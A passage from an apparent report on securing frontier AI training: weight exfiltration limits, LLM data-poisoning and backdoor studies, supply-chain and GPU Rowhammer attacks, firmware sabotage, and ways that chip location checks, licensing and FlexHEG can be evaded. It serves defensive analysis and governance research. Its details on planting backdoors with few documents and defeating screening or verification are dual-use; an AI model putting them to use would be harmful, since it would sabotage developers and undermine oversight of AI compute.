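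The SL5 draft settles this conflict in favour of security, by confining each Weight Enclave to one facility and moving large amounts of data on encrypted drives. A developer may have enclaves in several places but may not connect them directly by network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make geographically distributed training infeasible. They give one example that might still work, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients by courier once a day, but they call it speculative.

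With a daily courier, each site would take 5,760 steps of 15 seconds between exchanges. Over 90 days the sites would combine their work 90 times instead of about 518,000. The copies of the model would drift apart between deliveries, so the developer would need a training method that tolerates this. Reinforcement learning is a sensible starting point because sites can generate and score many attempts independently. The developer would need more chips or a longer run to make up for any loss of efficiency.

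The drives also create a new target, because a single portable drive carried by courier can hold the 2 TB of weights that the network limit protects. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without its key, so the key needs to travel separately. The receiving site also needs to check that nobody has altered the contents.

A single large site is the simplest answer for a developer that can find enough electricity in one place. A developer that cannot will have to choose between following the SL5 rule and doing a larger training run. It can partly solve this problem by keeping its most valuable model at one site and using its other sites for less sensitive models and experiments, which the draft allows outside the enclaves.

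### What egress limits miss

An insider can avoid the network by copying data to a portable drive, which takes 33 minutes for 2 TB at one gigabyte per second. Brown and colleagues leave this threat out of their calculations. Only physical measures can deal with it, such as blocked ports, searches at the exit and a rule that nobody works alone.

The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues list backups and developers' machines among the other exfiltration routes. If a company keeps encrypted checkpoints with an outside storage provider, a thief can take the large checkpoint file from there and needs only the small decryption key from the protected site. The SL5 draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, which are a good way to find forgotten routes like this one.

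The limit does not stop distillation, because the thief wants the answers themselves. The roughly 64 GB of exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting is less than a tenth of one day's traffic in the example above. Verification would not stop it either, because all of those answers would be genuine.

Egress limits can't stop the theft of know-how that an engineer can remember. A developer that spends its whole security budget on these limits may protect its current weights but still lose the knowledge it needs to stay ahead with the next model.

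## Experiments on sabotage of data, software and hardware

Limits on outgoing data don't stop an attacker who wants to damage a model rather than copy it. This attacker has to get something into the system, and it can be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour in a 13-billion-parameter model with about 1.7 MB of text, which a 10 Mbit/s link can carry in less than two seconds.

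Sabotage of a training run may stay hidden until the model is in use, when the developer has already paid for the whole run. Unlike theft of the weights, it may leave the developer without a model it can trust. Encryption does not help if a checkpoint was already poisoned when it was encrypted.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Earlier researchers had assumed that to insert one, an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption.

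The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats.

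With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not work. For the largest model:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens of poison
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016% of the training data
- 0.1% of the training data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in other tests. In one, a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

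Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker, and frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Two follow-up studies from 2026 had conflicting results on whether backdoors survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. With the more effective of two poison designs, the backdoor survived in agents with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard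 benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones, and poisoned models produced the attacker's output on at most 0.06% of prompts without the trigger.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added slanted contributions to public discussions in the training data, to make models favour one entity over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of the effect remained after instruction training in that model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

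The difference may come from the attackers' different goals. Post-training changes a model's general preferences, so it can remove a bias, but clean examples never contain a secret trigger, so they don't train the model to stop responding to it. Neither result shows that 250 documents could plant a backdoor that persists in a finished frontier assistant.

An attacker who can reach the post-training data needs even less poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests (90 of 4,500) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Developers often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. However, a small team can read all 4,500 examples, which would be impossible with 260 billion tokens.

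### Why screening remains unreliable

If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000, or about 42 million tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a common training dataset. The same share of a 260-billion-token dataset would be about 700 million tokens, so this filter would make the attack harder without ruling it out.

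The 99% figure is also generous, because a capable attacker can test poison against similar filters before planting it. A slanted forum post is harder to recognise than random gibberish because it looks like any other opinion. In other work that Souly and colleagues describe, researchers made a model learn a response to a chosen prompt without including either in the training data, so a filter that searches for the trigger would find nothing.

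Testing the finished model has a similar weakness, since the tester does not know the trigger. Thiergart and colleagues consider current screening insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also warn that an attacker could combine poisoned data with compromised software, for example by disabling the filter that should detect the poisoned data.

A developer can still make the attack harder by recording the source of each document, limiting how much text comes from any one source, and hashing the dataset after screening. The hash can reveal poisoned text that an insider adds later, but not poisoned text that an outsider put on the web before the developer collected the data.

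### How a malicious package gets in

Training code depends on hundreds of packages written by other people, which is how the malicious torchtriton package reached users of PyTorch in December 2022. According to the PyTorch project's own notice, the attack worked like this:

1. PyTorch published daily test versions on its own server, along with a helper package called torchtriton.
2. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software.
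3. The standard installer looked in both places and preferred the public catalogue, so people who installed the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package.
4. When a program loaded the package, hidden code collected environment variables (where programmers often keep passwords), the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory.
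5. The code sent these out disguised as lookups of internet addresses, which many firewalls allow.

The project removed the dependency, renamed its own package and reserved the old name on PyPI. The regular releases of PyTorch were safe.

Similar attacks have continued. Guo and Tomlinson describe a criminal group, NullBulge, that poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024. In late November 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed security incidents from the previous few weeks, including a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' models.

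Torchtriton stole credentials, but code running in the same place could have altered a training program instead. On an air-gapped network, torchtriton could not have sent the stolen files out, but sabotage would not have required sending data out.

Software publishers can release several kinds of evidence with their software. A signed build carries the publisher's digital signature. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so outsiders can check the published one. Model signing applies a digital signature to a model's weights. The table shows how these measures would perform against three ways of inserting malicious code.

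| Defence | Lookalike package, as in 2022 | Hijacked build server | Malicious change to the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build | Stops it if the installer knows whose signature to expect | Fails if the server can use the signing key | Fails |
| Provenance record | Stops it if the installer requires a record from the right project | Fails if the intruder can forge the record | Fails, but helps investigators trace the change |
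| Reproducible build | Stops it if somebody rebuilds the package before installation | Detects it | Fails |
| Model signing | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The conditions in the first column matter because the attacker in 2022 could have signed the malicious package with their own key, and an installer that accepted any valid signature would have let it through. Model signing fails in every case because it happens after training, so if the training software was malicious, the developer signs a sabotaged model.

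The right-hand column is the hardest to deal with. An attacker who takes over a programmer's account can submit malicious source code, which the project's own system then builds, signs and documents correctly. Reviewing the code helps, and so does waiting before installing new packages. PyTorch found the malicious package within about five days, so a developer that installed only packages at least a week old would have avoided it. But a week's delay also leaves known flaws unrepaired for that week, and Guo and Tomlinson note that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. It would be sensible to delay routine updates but not urgent repairs.

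### Changing a program after the check

Signatures show that a program was intact when the machine loaded it. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can interfere afterwards. A flaw in a GPU program may let oversized input overwrite the program's return address and redirect it to other code. An attacker who controls the application on the main processor can also launch the wrong GPU program. If that program is also genuine, checking its hash against a list of approved programs won't detect the switch.

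WarpGuard records the path a GPU program takes and which part of the main application launched it, then compares both with a map of permitted behaviour. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work for Nvidia, reproduced an attack that redirects a GPU program, and WarpGuard detected it. They used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer for devices such as robots, and assumed that the operating system and drivers were trustworthy. Performance on a training cluster could differ and would need to be measured there.

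### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can also use a technique called Rowhammer to change data without exploiting a software flaw. GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Repeatedly reading one row in quick succession drains charge from neighbouring rows, and a bit there may flip before the memory's next routine refresh.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a discrete Nvidia graphics card, the RTX A6000 workstation card. The card's memory has a defence that tracks up to 16 heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed it by reading as many as 24 rows in rotation. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row, and they found eight flips in four sections of memory.

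One flip can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has five bits for its exponent, which sets its scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹⁶:

- 0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

With one such flip, the average accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from about 71% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. The best of the five fell from 80% to 0.02%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

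GPUHammer required the attacker to share the GPU with the victim and error correction to be off. The models it attacked had finished training. During training, a weight as large as 655 would probably cause a sudden jump in the model's error, and the developer could return to the last checkpoint. This makes GPUHammer better suited to vandalism than to planting a backdoor.

Turning on error correction stopped the attack, but it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10% and used about 6% of the memory. Nvidia pointed to this result in a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

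A year later, much of the same team broke that defence in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They found that the memory performs early refreshes only about once in every 72 routine refresh intervals, so they could spend more time on the rows beside their target and less on decoys. On the same type of card, with error correction off, the number of bit flips rose from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte.

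The card's error correction stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like one, in which case the card "repairs" a fourth bit and carries on. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The detected errors came about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the card until a reset. If restoring a cloud server takes 0.3 hours:

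- 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3) ≈ 23% of the time lost

They also used the flips to alter the tables that define which memory each program may use. After four days of preparation, an attack of less than two minutes gave an ordinary user full control of the host computer. Full control is a much greater danger to a training run than a corrupted weight, because the attacker can quietly change the code, the data and the logs.

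So far the attacks have worked only on one generation of workstation cards, although cloud companies also rent these out.

| Hardware | Result |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards, error correction off | About 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte |
| RTX A6000, error correction on | 94 detected errors and one silent error |
| A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards | No flips |
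| A30 and A100 data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory | No flips |
| H100 and newer data-centre cards | Not tested in either study |

H100s have not been proven safe, although there is no evidence of a working attack on them. Newer memory corrects some errors internally, which could prevent damage but also hide single bit flips from researchers. Lin and colleagues expect that three flips close together could still get past this correction.

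A developer with its own cluster does not share GPUs with strangers, but it may run code from AI agents or junior staff who should not control the host. It should keep error correction on and investigate any sudden rise in corrected errors, though the error counter on the tested card became unreliable after a few thousand errors. The provider of the three rented cards in the GPUThor study had left error correction off and gave customers no way to turn it on, so cloud customers should ask about it.

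Administrators may also miss the warning. According to a notice from the research-computing consortium OSG (2026), Nvidia has published new guidance, but the flaw has no CVE, the public reference number that many security scanners use.

### Sabotage below the operating system

A server's baseboard management controller is a better target than a single GPU because it controls the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson cite an Nvidia analysis that found several ways to attack these controllers, including insecure remote interfaces, leaked credentials, and routes from the controller into the server.

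The controller also reports the server's temperature, power use and fan speeds. An intruder who controls it could falsify these readings, so an operator looking for sabotage needs some measurements from another source, such as power meters in the rack.

An attacker who controls the controller can reach the UEFI firmware, which prepares the hardware and starts the operating system. The attacker can hide malicious code in a flash chip on the motherboard. Anyone who rents a whole server without a virtual machine may have enough access to plant such code, which would remain there for the next customer. A cloud company should therefore rewrite and check the firmware between customers, using a root of trust that customers cannot change.

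The evidence on sabotage through management controllers is weaker than the evidence on poisoned data. Guo and Tomlinson collect known flaws and plausible attack routes, but they report no experiment in which anyone sabotaged a training run this way, and they give no costs for the defences.

### Faults that look like sabotage

Faulty chips can corrupt a training run even without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson write that many of them pass the manufacturers' tests. Google looks for defective chips with software checks, hardware screening and redundant computation.

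A saboteur could pass these faults off as ordinary hardware failures. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted unexpectedly about every three hours, so one extra crash a day would hardly stand out. GPUThor can also make a healthy card look defective. After 18 hours of the attack, the A6000 had run out of spare memory rows in one section and set the warning that qualifies a card for replacement. An operator might return the card to the manufacturer without looking for an attacker.

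Fast recovery can make this worse. Guo and Tomlinson recommend systems that replay only the failed part of a training step, which saves time and money. But if the system clears the failed machine's memory and continues, it may erase the evidence. The operator should save the logs and a copy of the firmware from at least a sample of failed machines.

Repeating the calculation on different hardware helps separate the possible causes. If only one machine gives the wrong answer, it has a fault or compromised firmware, and engineers can take it out of service before finding out which. If both machines give the same wrong answer, the likely cause is the code or the data.

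### Detecting sabotage and recovering from it

To investigate a run afterwards, a developer needs a log that an intruder cannot quietly rewrite. In a hash-linked log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

new hash = hash(previous hash + new entry)

Changing an old entry in a hash-chained log changes every later hash. An intruder with full access could recalculate them all, so the developer has to keep the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot reach, such as a separate machine that only accepts additions. Useful entries include the code version, the documents in each training step and the hash of each signed checkpoint. The hashes can prove that nobody edited the log later, but an entry that was false when it was written would still pass the check.

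The developer can also recalculate a random sample of steps on separate machines. In a 90-day run of about 518,000 steps, rechecking 1% adds roughly 1% to the computing bill:

- chance of catching at least one of 500 altered steps: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%
- chance of catching at least one of 10 altered steps: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Recomputing a sample of the training on a trusted machine is good at detecting persistent tampering but often misses a few precise changes. As with verifying a model's answers, the sample must be unpredictable and the comparison has to allow for rounding. Recomputation also cannot detect poisoned documents, because an uncompromised machine that trains on the same documents gets the same result.

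An intruder could instead alter the weights between two steps, leaving both calculations correct. The developer can catch this by comparing a hash of the weights at the end of one step with a hash of the weights at the start of the next. Hashing terabytes after every step would be slow, so a realistic system might do so only at checkpoints and for the sampled steps.

After finding sabotage, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before it began. This requires keeping old checkpoints as well as the latest few. Storing one full 14 TB checkpoint per day for 90 days takes 1,260 TB, which costs about $25,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 an hour each costs $480,000 a day, so keeping the old checkpoints is worth the cost if it saves a few hours of retraining a month.

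Poisoned data is harder to undo because it is spread through the whole run. If 250 poisoned documents appear at random over 90 days, the first will appear after about nine hours on average, so going back to a checkpoint from before it means starting almost from the beginning. By day 36, the model would have trained on about 100 of them, which was too few to implant a working backdoor in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Removing the remaining poison and resuming from that day's checkpoint would save 36 days, but their results do not show whether the earlier documents would leave a weakness that later poison could exploit.

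Malicious firmware on a server can corrupt a clean checkpoint, so the operator should replace or rewrite the firmware first, then rebuild the software from trusted sources, and load the weights last.

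## Engineering designs for governance mechanisms in AI chips

A government that wants to limit how another country uses AI chips has no access to the servers that hold them, and the people who do have access may be the ones breaking the rule. Engineers have therefore proposed building checks into the chip or attaching them to it. Location verification tests where a chip is. Offline licensing makes a chip stop working when its permit runs out. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a small security processor beside the chip to check what the chip does.

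An exporter could use these designs to detect smuggling, and a treaty partner could use them to confirm that a rival is keeping to a limit on training. A customer who rents a GPU might want to know that it is in the country named in the contract.

### Location verification

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a method that uses the time a signal takes to travel:

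1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and records the matching public key.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number over the internet.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

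maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and routers add delay. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away, so it cannot be in China. A chip a few kilometres from the border of a restricted country is harder to locate this way, and may also need a satellite signal.

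Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested delay measurements on rented GPUs without using the chips' keys. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, the smallest circle derived from timings to 30 landmarks had a radius of 3,168 km. The timings ruled out nine of eleven other cities, including New York, but not Reykjavik. Results were much better for an Nvidia B200 because 169 probes around the world measured the delay to it. The researchers discarded one probe whose reading was physically impossible, and the rest placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven decoys. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to 79 km. Good coverage by nearby landmarks is therefore more important than sophisticated mathematics.

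A dishonest owner can delay the chip's response, but that only makes the chip look further away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst about any chip that fails to prove it is in a permitted location. Private fibre is more of a problem because it avoids the usual detours, so a server that estimates distance from typical internet delays can place the chip too close. Radio signals also travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre. A cautious regulator would use that higher speed, which increases the radius of the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 km.

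Suppose a smuggler leaves a small computer at the declared address and moves the chip 3,000 km away. If the computer relays each challenge to the chip for signing, the extra round trip adds about 30 milliseconds over fibre, and the chip fails the test. But if the smuggler has copied the chip's private key, the small computer can sign the challenge itself and pass.

The root of trust is the private key in each chip, together with the manufacturer's record of genuine keys. Each extracted key hides only one chip, so a smuggler would have to extract 1,000 keys to hide 1,000 chips. Someone who stole the key that the manufacturer uses to certify its chips could do far more damage by certifying chips that do not exist. The TEE.fail attack on server processors suggests that an accelerator's key may not be safe either.

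Systems that do not make the chip sign each timed challenge are easier to cheat. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent relaying by measuring tiny delays inside the GPU, which form a fingerprint that another GPU does not reproduce. However, their network probes timed the host computer's reply, not a calculation on the GPU. A provider could pass both tests by answering the probes from a machine at the claimed site and forwarding the customer's work to the right GPU somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay present the method as one for cooperative hosts.

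Location checking is nevertheless the only one of the three designs in large-scale use. Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud providers outside the United States to run the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and combines server data with communication delays.

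Nvidia would not say whether chip tracking could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Tracking can probably help Nvidia notice when a provider's chips go missing. But a smuggled chip that stops reporting still works, and a chip in an approved country may be serving a customer in a restricted one. Location pings also conflict with good security at the most sensitive sites, because an air-gapped cluster cannot answer a server on the internet.

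### Offline licensing

A licence in this design is a small signed file that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues set out a version that James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, proposed in 2024:

1. The factory stores the licence issuer's public key and a unique device number in the chip, where the owner cannot change them.
2. The issuer signs a licence that contains the device number, a serial number and an allowance of work.
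3. The chip checks the signature and the device number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence it accepted.
4. A meter in the chip subtracts work from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory or energy used. Petrie favours clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip, because they are fairly easy to count and difficult to falsify. For a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second, a 30-day licence would allow:

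- 30 days × 86,400 seconds × 2 × 10⁹ cycles ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles

The device number stops an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the serial number stops the owner from reusing an old one. Both protections require memory that keeps its contents without power, because otherwise the owner could restore the allowance by switching the chip off and on.

Installing old firmware can also bypass the meter. An early version may contain a flaw or have no meter, and it still has a valid signature from the manufacturer. With rollback protection, the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept and rejects anything older.

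The chip does not need an internet connection, because a courier can bring licences on a drive. The design therefore suits an air-gapped cluster better than location pings do.

The root of trust is the chip's fixed start-up code and the issuer's public key. An attacker gains nothing by reading the public key out of a chip, but one who stole the issuer's private key could license every chip in the system. The issuer should therefore keep the private key in a hardware security module, or the chips should require signatures from several issuers. The signature algorithm also has to be replaceable.

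A chip's owner may be able to run altered firmware without the signing key by tampering with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe voltage glitching as the most common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker installs altered firmware and briefly disturbs the chip's power supply as the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly pass. People have sold add-on circuits that automate this attack on games consoles, so it can be cheap to repeat once somebody has worked out the timing. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

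Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of its processors, through Intel On Demand. This shows that a chipmaker can issue and check licences, but a company that wants a processor feature has much less reason to attack the mechanism than a state that wants to train a forbidden model. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still described research on licensing AI hardware as nascent. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add periodic authorisation to existing accelerators, but only with substantial help from the companies that design them.

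### FlexHEG

A licence can limit how much a chip computes but cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast. FlexHEG aims to enforce more detailed rules, such as requiring safety tests for any model trained with above a certain amount of computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, sets out the idea.

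A sealed enclosure would contain the accelerator, its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small computer that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. A training run would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares which accelerators need to exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the accelerators on this list. It creates a session key for its own outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to them. An accelerator that is not on the list cannot read the traffic, so a rule can limit the size of the cluster.
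3. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which compares them with the current rules.
4. The guarantee processors combine their records and sign a statement, for example that the run used less computation than the agreed limit. The statement need not reveal the exact amount or anything else about the model.
5. If the owners have agreed to enforcement as well as checking, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks a rule.

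Working out from this traffic what a training run really did is a hard problem in itself, which methods for verifying training address.

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power the encryption would take, using an H100 that can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second and assuming 75 operations per encrypted byte:

- traffic to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes per second: about 0.5%
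- traffic between neighbouring GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second: about 3%
- traffic to the GPU's own memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second: about 11%

One argument for building the guarantee processor into the network card is that there is the least data to encrypt there. Operators can also replace a network card without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary in its data centres. However, much of the computation happens outside the card, so the guarantee processor would also need to read the accelerator's memory directly.

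The rules would be updatable, and the power to change them could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If five states shared control and any three could approve a change, no single government could rewrite the rules or veto a repair. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so that owners could not avoid new rules by keeping old firmware.

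FlexHEG's root of trust is the key and start-up code in the guarantee processor, and the enclosure has to protect both. Anyone who extracted one device's key could sign false statements for that device. The damage could spread to other devices, because each device also holds the session keys of every device that sends it data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. An owner might then get around a limit on cluster size without breaking into most of the chips.

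The easiest way to attack a guarantee processor added after manufacture is probably to detach it, or to divert some accelerators before anyone installs the processors on them. If the guarantee processor is built into the accelerator, the attacker has to get through the enclosure or find a flaw in the software.

The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 took high-resolution measurements of power use, a small part of the full design. Three months later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that determined states could probably get around both on-chip checks and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Petrie and Aarne's goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027 now looks very optimistic.

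### Keeping the owner out

How much physical protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner fears being caught tampering with it. A company subject to domestic law usually does, so a tamper-evident seal, which shows inspectors whether someone has opened the enclosure, may be enough. A seal will not deter a state that has decided to leave a treaty openly. In that case, the enclosure has to respond to tampering automatically, before the state can disable the rules the chip enforces.

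One type of enclosure has a fine mesh of conducting wire in its walls and measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody drills through it. Another sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in how they reflect. The sensors need a battery because an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging the machine. A third approach avoids the battery by deriving the secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so cutting the wall destroys the key.

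Erasing the keys stops the owner from making false statements about the chip but leaves them with a working accelerator. To prevent its use, the enclosure has to destroy something the accelerator needs. On existing hardware, a capacitor could send a damaging voltage through the chip. In a new design, the manufacturer could scatter thousands or millions of one-time switches through the chip that permanently disable it when set off. Petrie and Aarne also discuss a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited.

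Such a system has to be extremely reliable. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would lose about two accelerators a week. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. A closed loop of cooling liquid inside the enclosure could transfer this heat through the wall, so the wall would need no gaps for pipes.

The best evidence that enclosures work comes from much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

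That cost is what matters most for a treaty. RAND's strongest class of attacker has up to $1 billion for one operation. If a forbidden training run needs 10,000 accelerators and the attacker has to open every one, the attack exceeds that budget only if each break-in costs more than $100,000 on average. The first few will cost much more than the rest, because the attacker learns from them. This is a good argument for giving every chip its own keys and for avoiding rules that fail when a few chips are compromised.

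### Lead times and the chips already sold

Designers can add these functions in four ways, and the faster ones tend to be less secure.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New accelerator design | Years of work by the chipmaker | Does nothing for existing chips |
| Module added to an existing accelerator | A separate device and a secure installation process | The owner may be able to detach it |
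| Firmware update | Signatures and technical help from the chipmaker | Relies on the chip's existing protection against physical attack |
| Software in a trusted execution environment | No new hardware if the processors support it | Can document compliant work but cannot stop the owner from running other software |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a mechanism to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Old chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole transition would take:

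- at best: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years
- at worst: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

The estimated period begins only when chipmakers start serious work. The estimate also assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, older chips will matter for longer.

Owners who want to break the rules can refuse to install a firmware update on chips they have already bought. A government can refuse to sell them new chips, or a treaty can require inspectors to see the update installed, but neither measure helps with undeclared chips. An agreement that relied only on new hardware would therefore leave its members free to train on old hardware for several years. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching network monitors and power meters to existing clusters, along with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They also warn that owners may have to replace chips that are too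 insecure to check.

### The argument over backdoors

Supporters of these mechanisms point first to smuggling. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paper export licences do not show where a chip ends up. Supporters also argue that verification could make agreements possible between states that do not trust each other, since neither would have to show the other its models.

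Some supporters think better checks would increase exports, because a government that can locate chips has less reason to ban sales to whole regions. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis made this case in a letter to Congress. The companies develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from a law requiring it.

Chipmakers worry that foreign customers may not want chips that send information to an American company or government, and may buy Chinese ones instead. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The following month its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

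The security objection is strongest against a remote off switch, because a flaw in a feature present on every accelerator could let one attacker stop hospitals, banks and laboratories at the same time. Location verification does not need an off switch, since the chip only has to sign a number. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping FlexHEG's tamper response physically separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it over a network. They also want the whole design to be open source, so that rival governments can inspect it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing randomly chosen chips with the published design, or installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree.

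These are good answers to the fear of a hidden switch, but an issuer can still stop a licensed chip by refusing to renew its licence. An attacker who takes the issuer offline can also stop chips, intentionally or not, although owners who renew a 30-day licence ten days early would have ten days to find a solution. A thief with the licensing key could shut down a chip by sending it a licence with the highest possible serial number and almost no allowance, because the chip would then reject every genuine licence. Designers could prevent this by having chips refuse large jumps in serial number.

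Requiring all five states in a group to approve each of FlexHEG's compulsory updates would let any one of them stop everyone's chips within three months by withholding its signature. If only three approvals were required, three states would have to withhold theirs. A treaty could instead let chips keep following the old rules when the states fail to agree, but then a known security flaw might go unrepaired.

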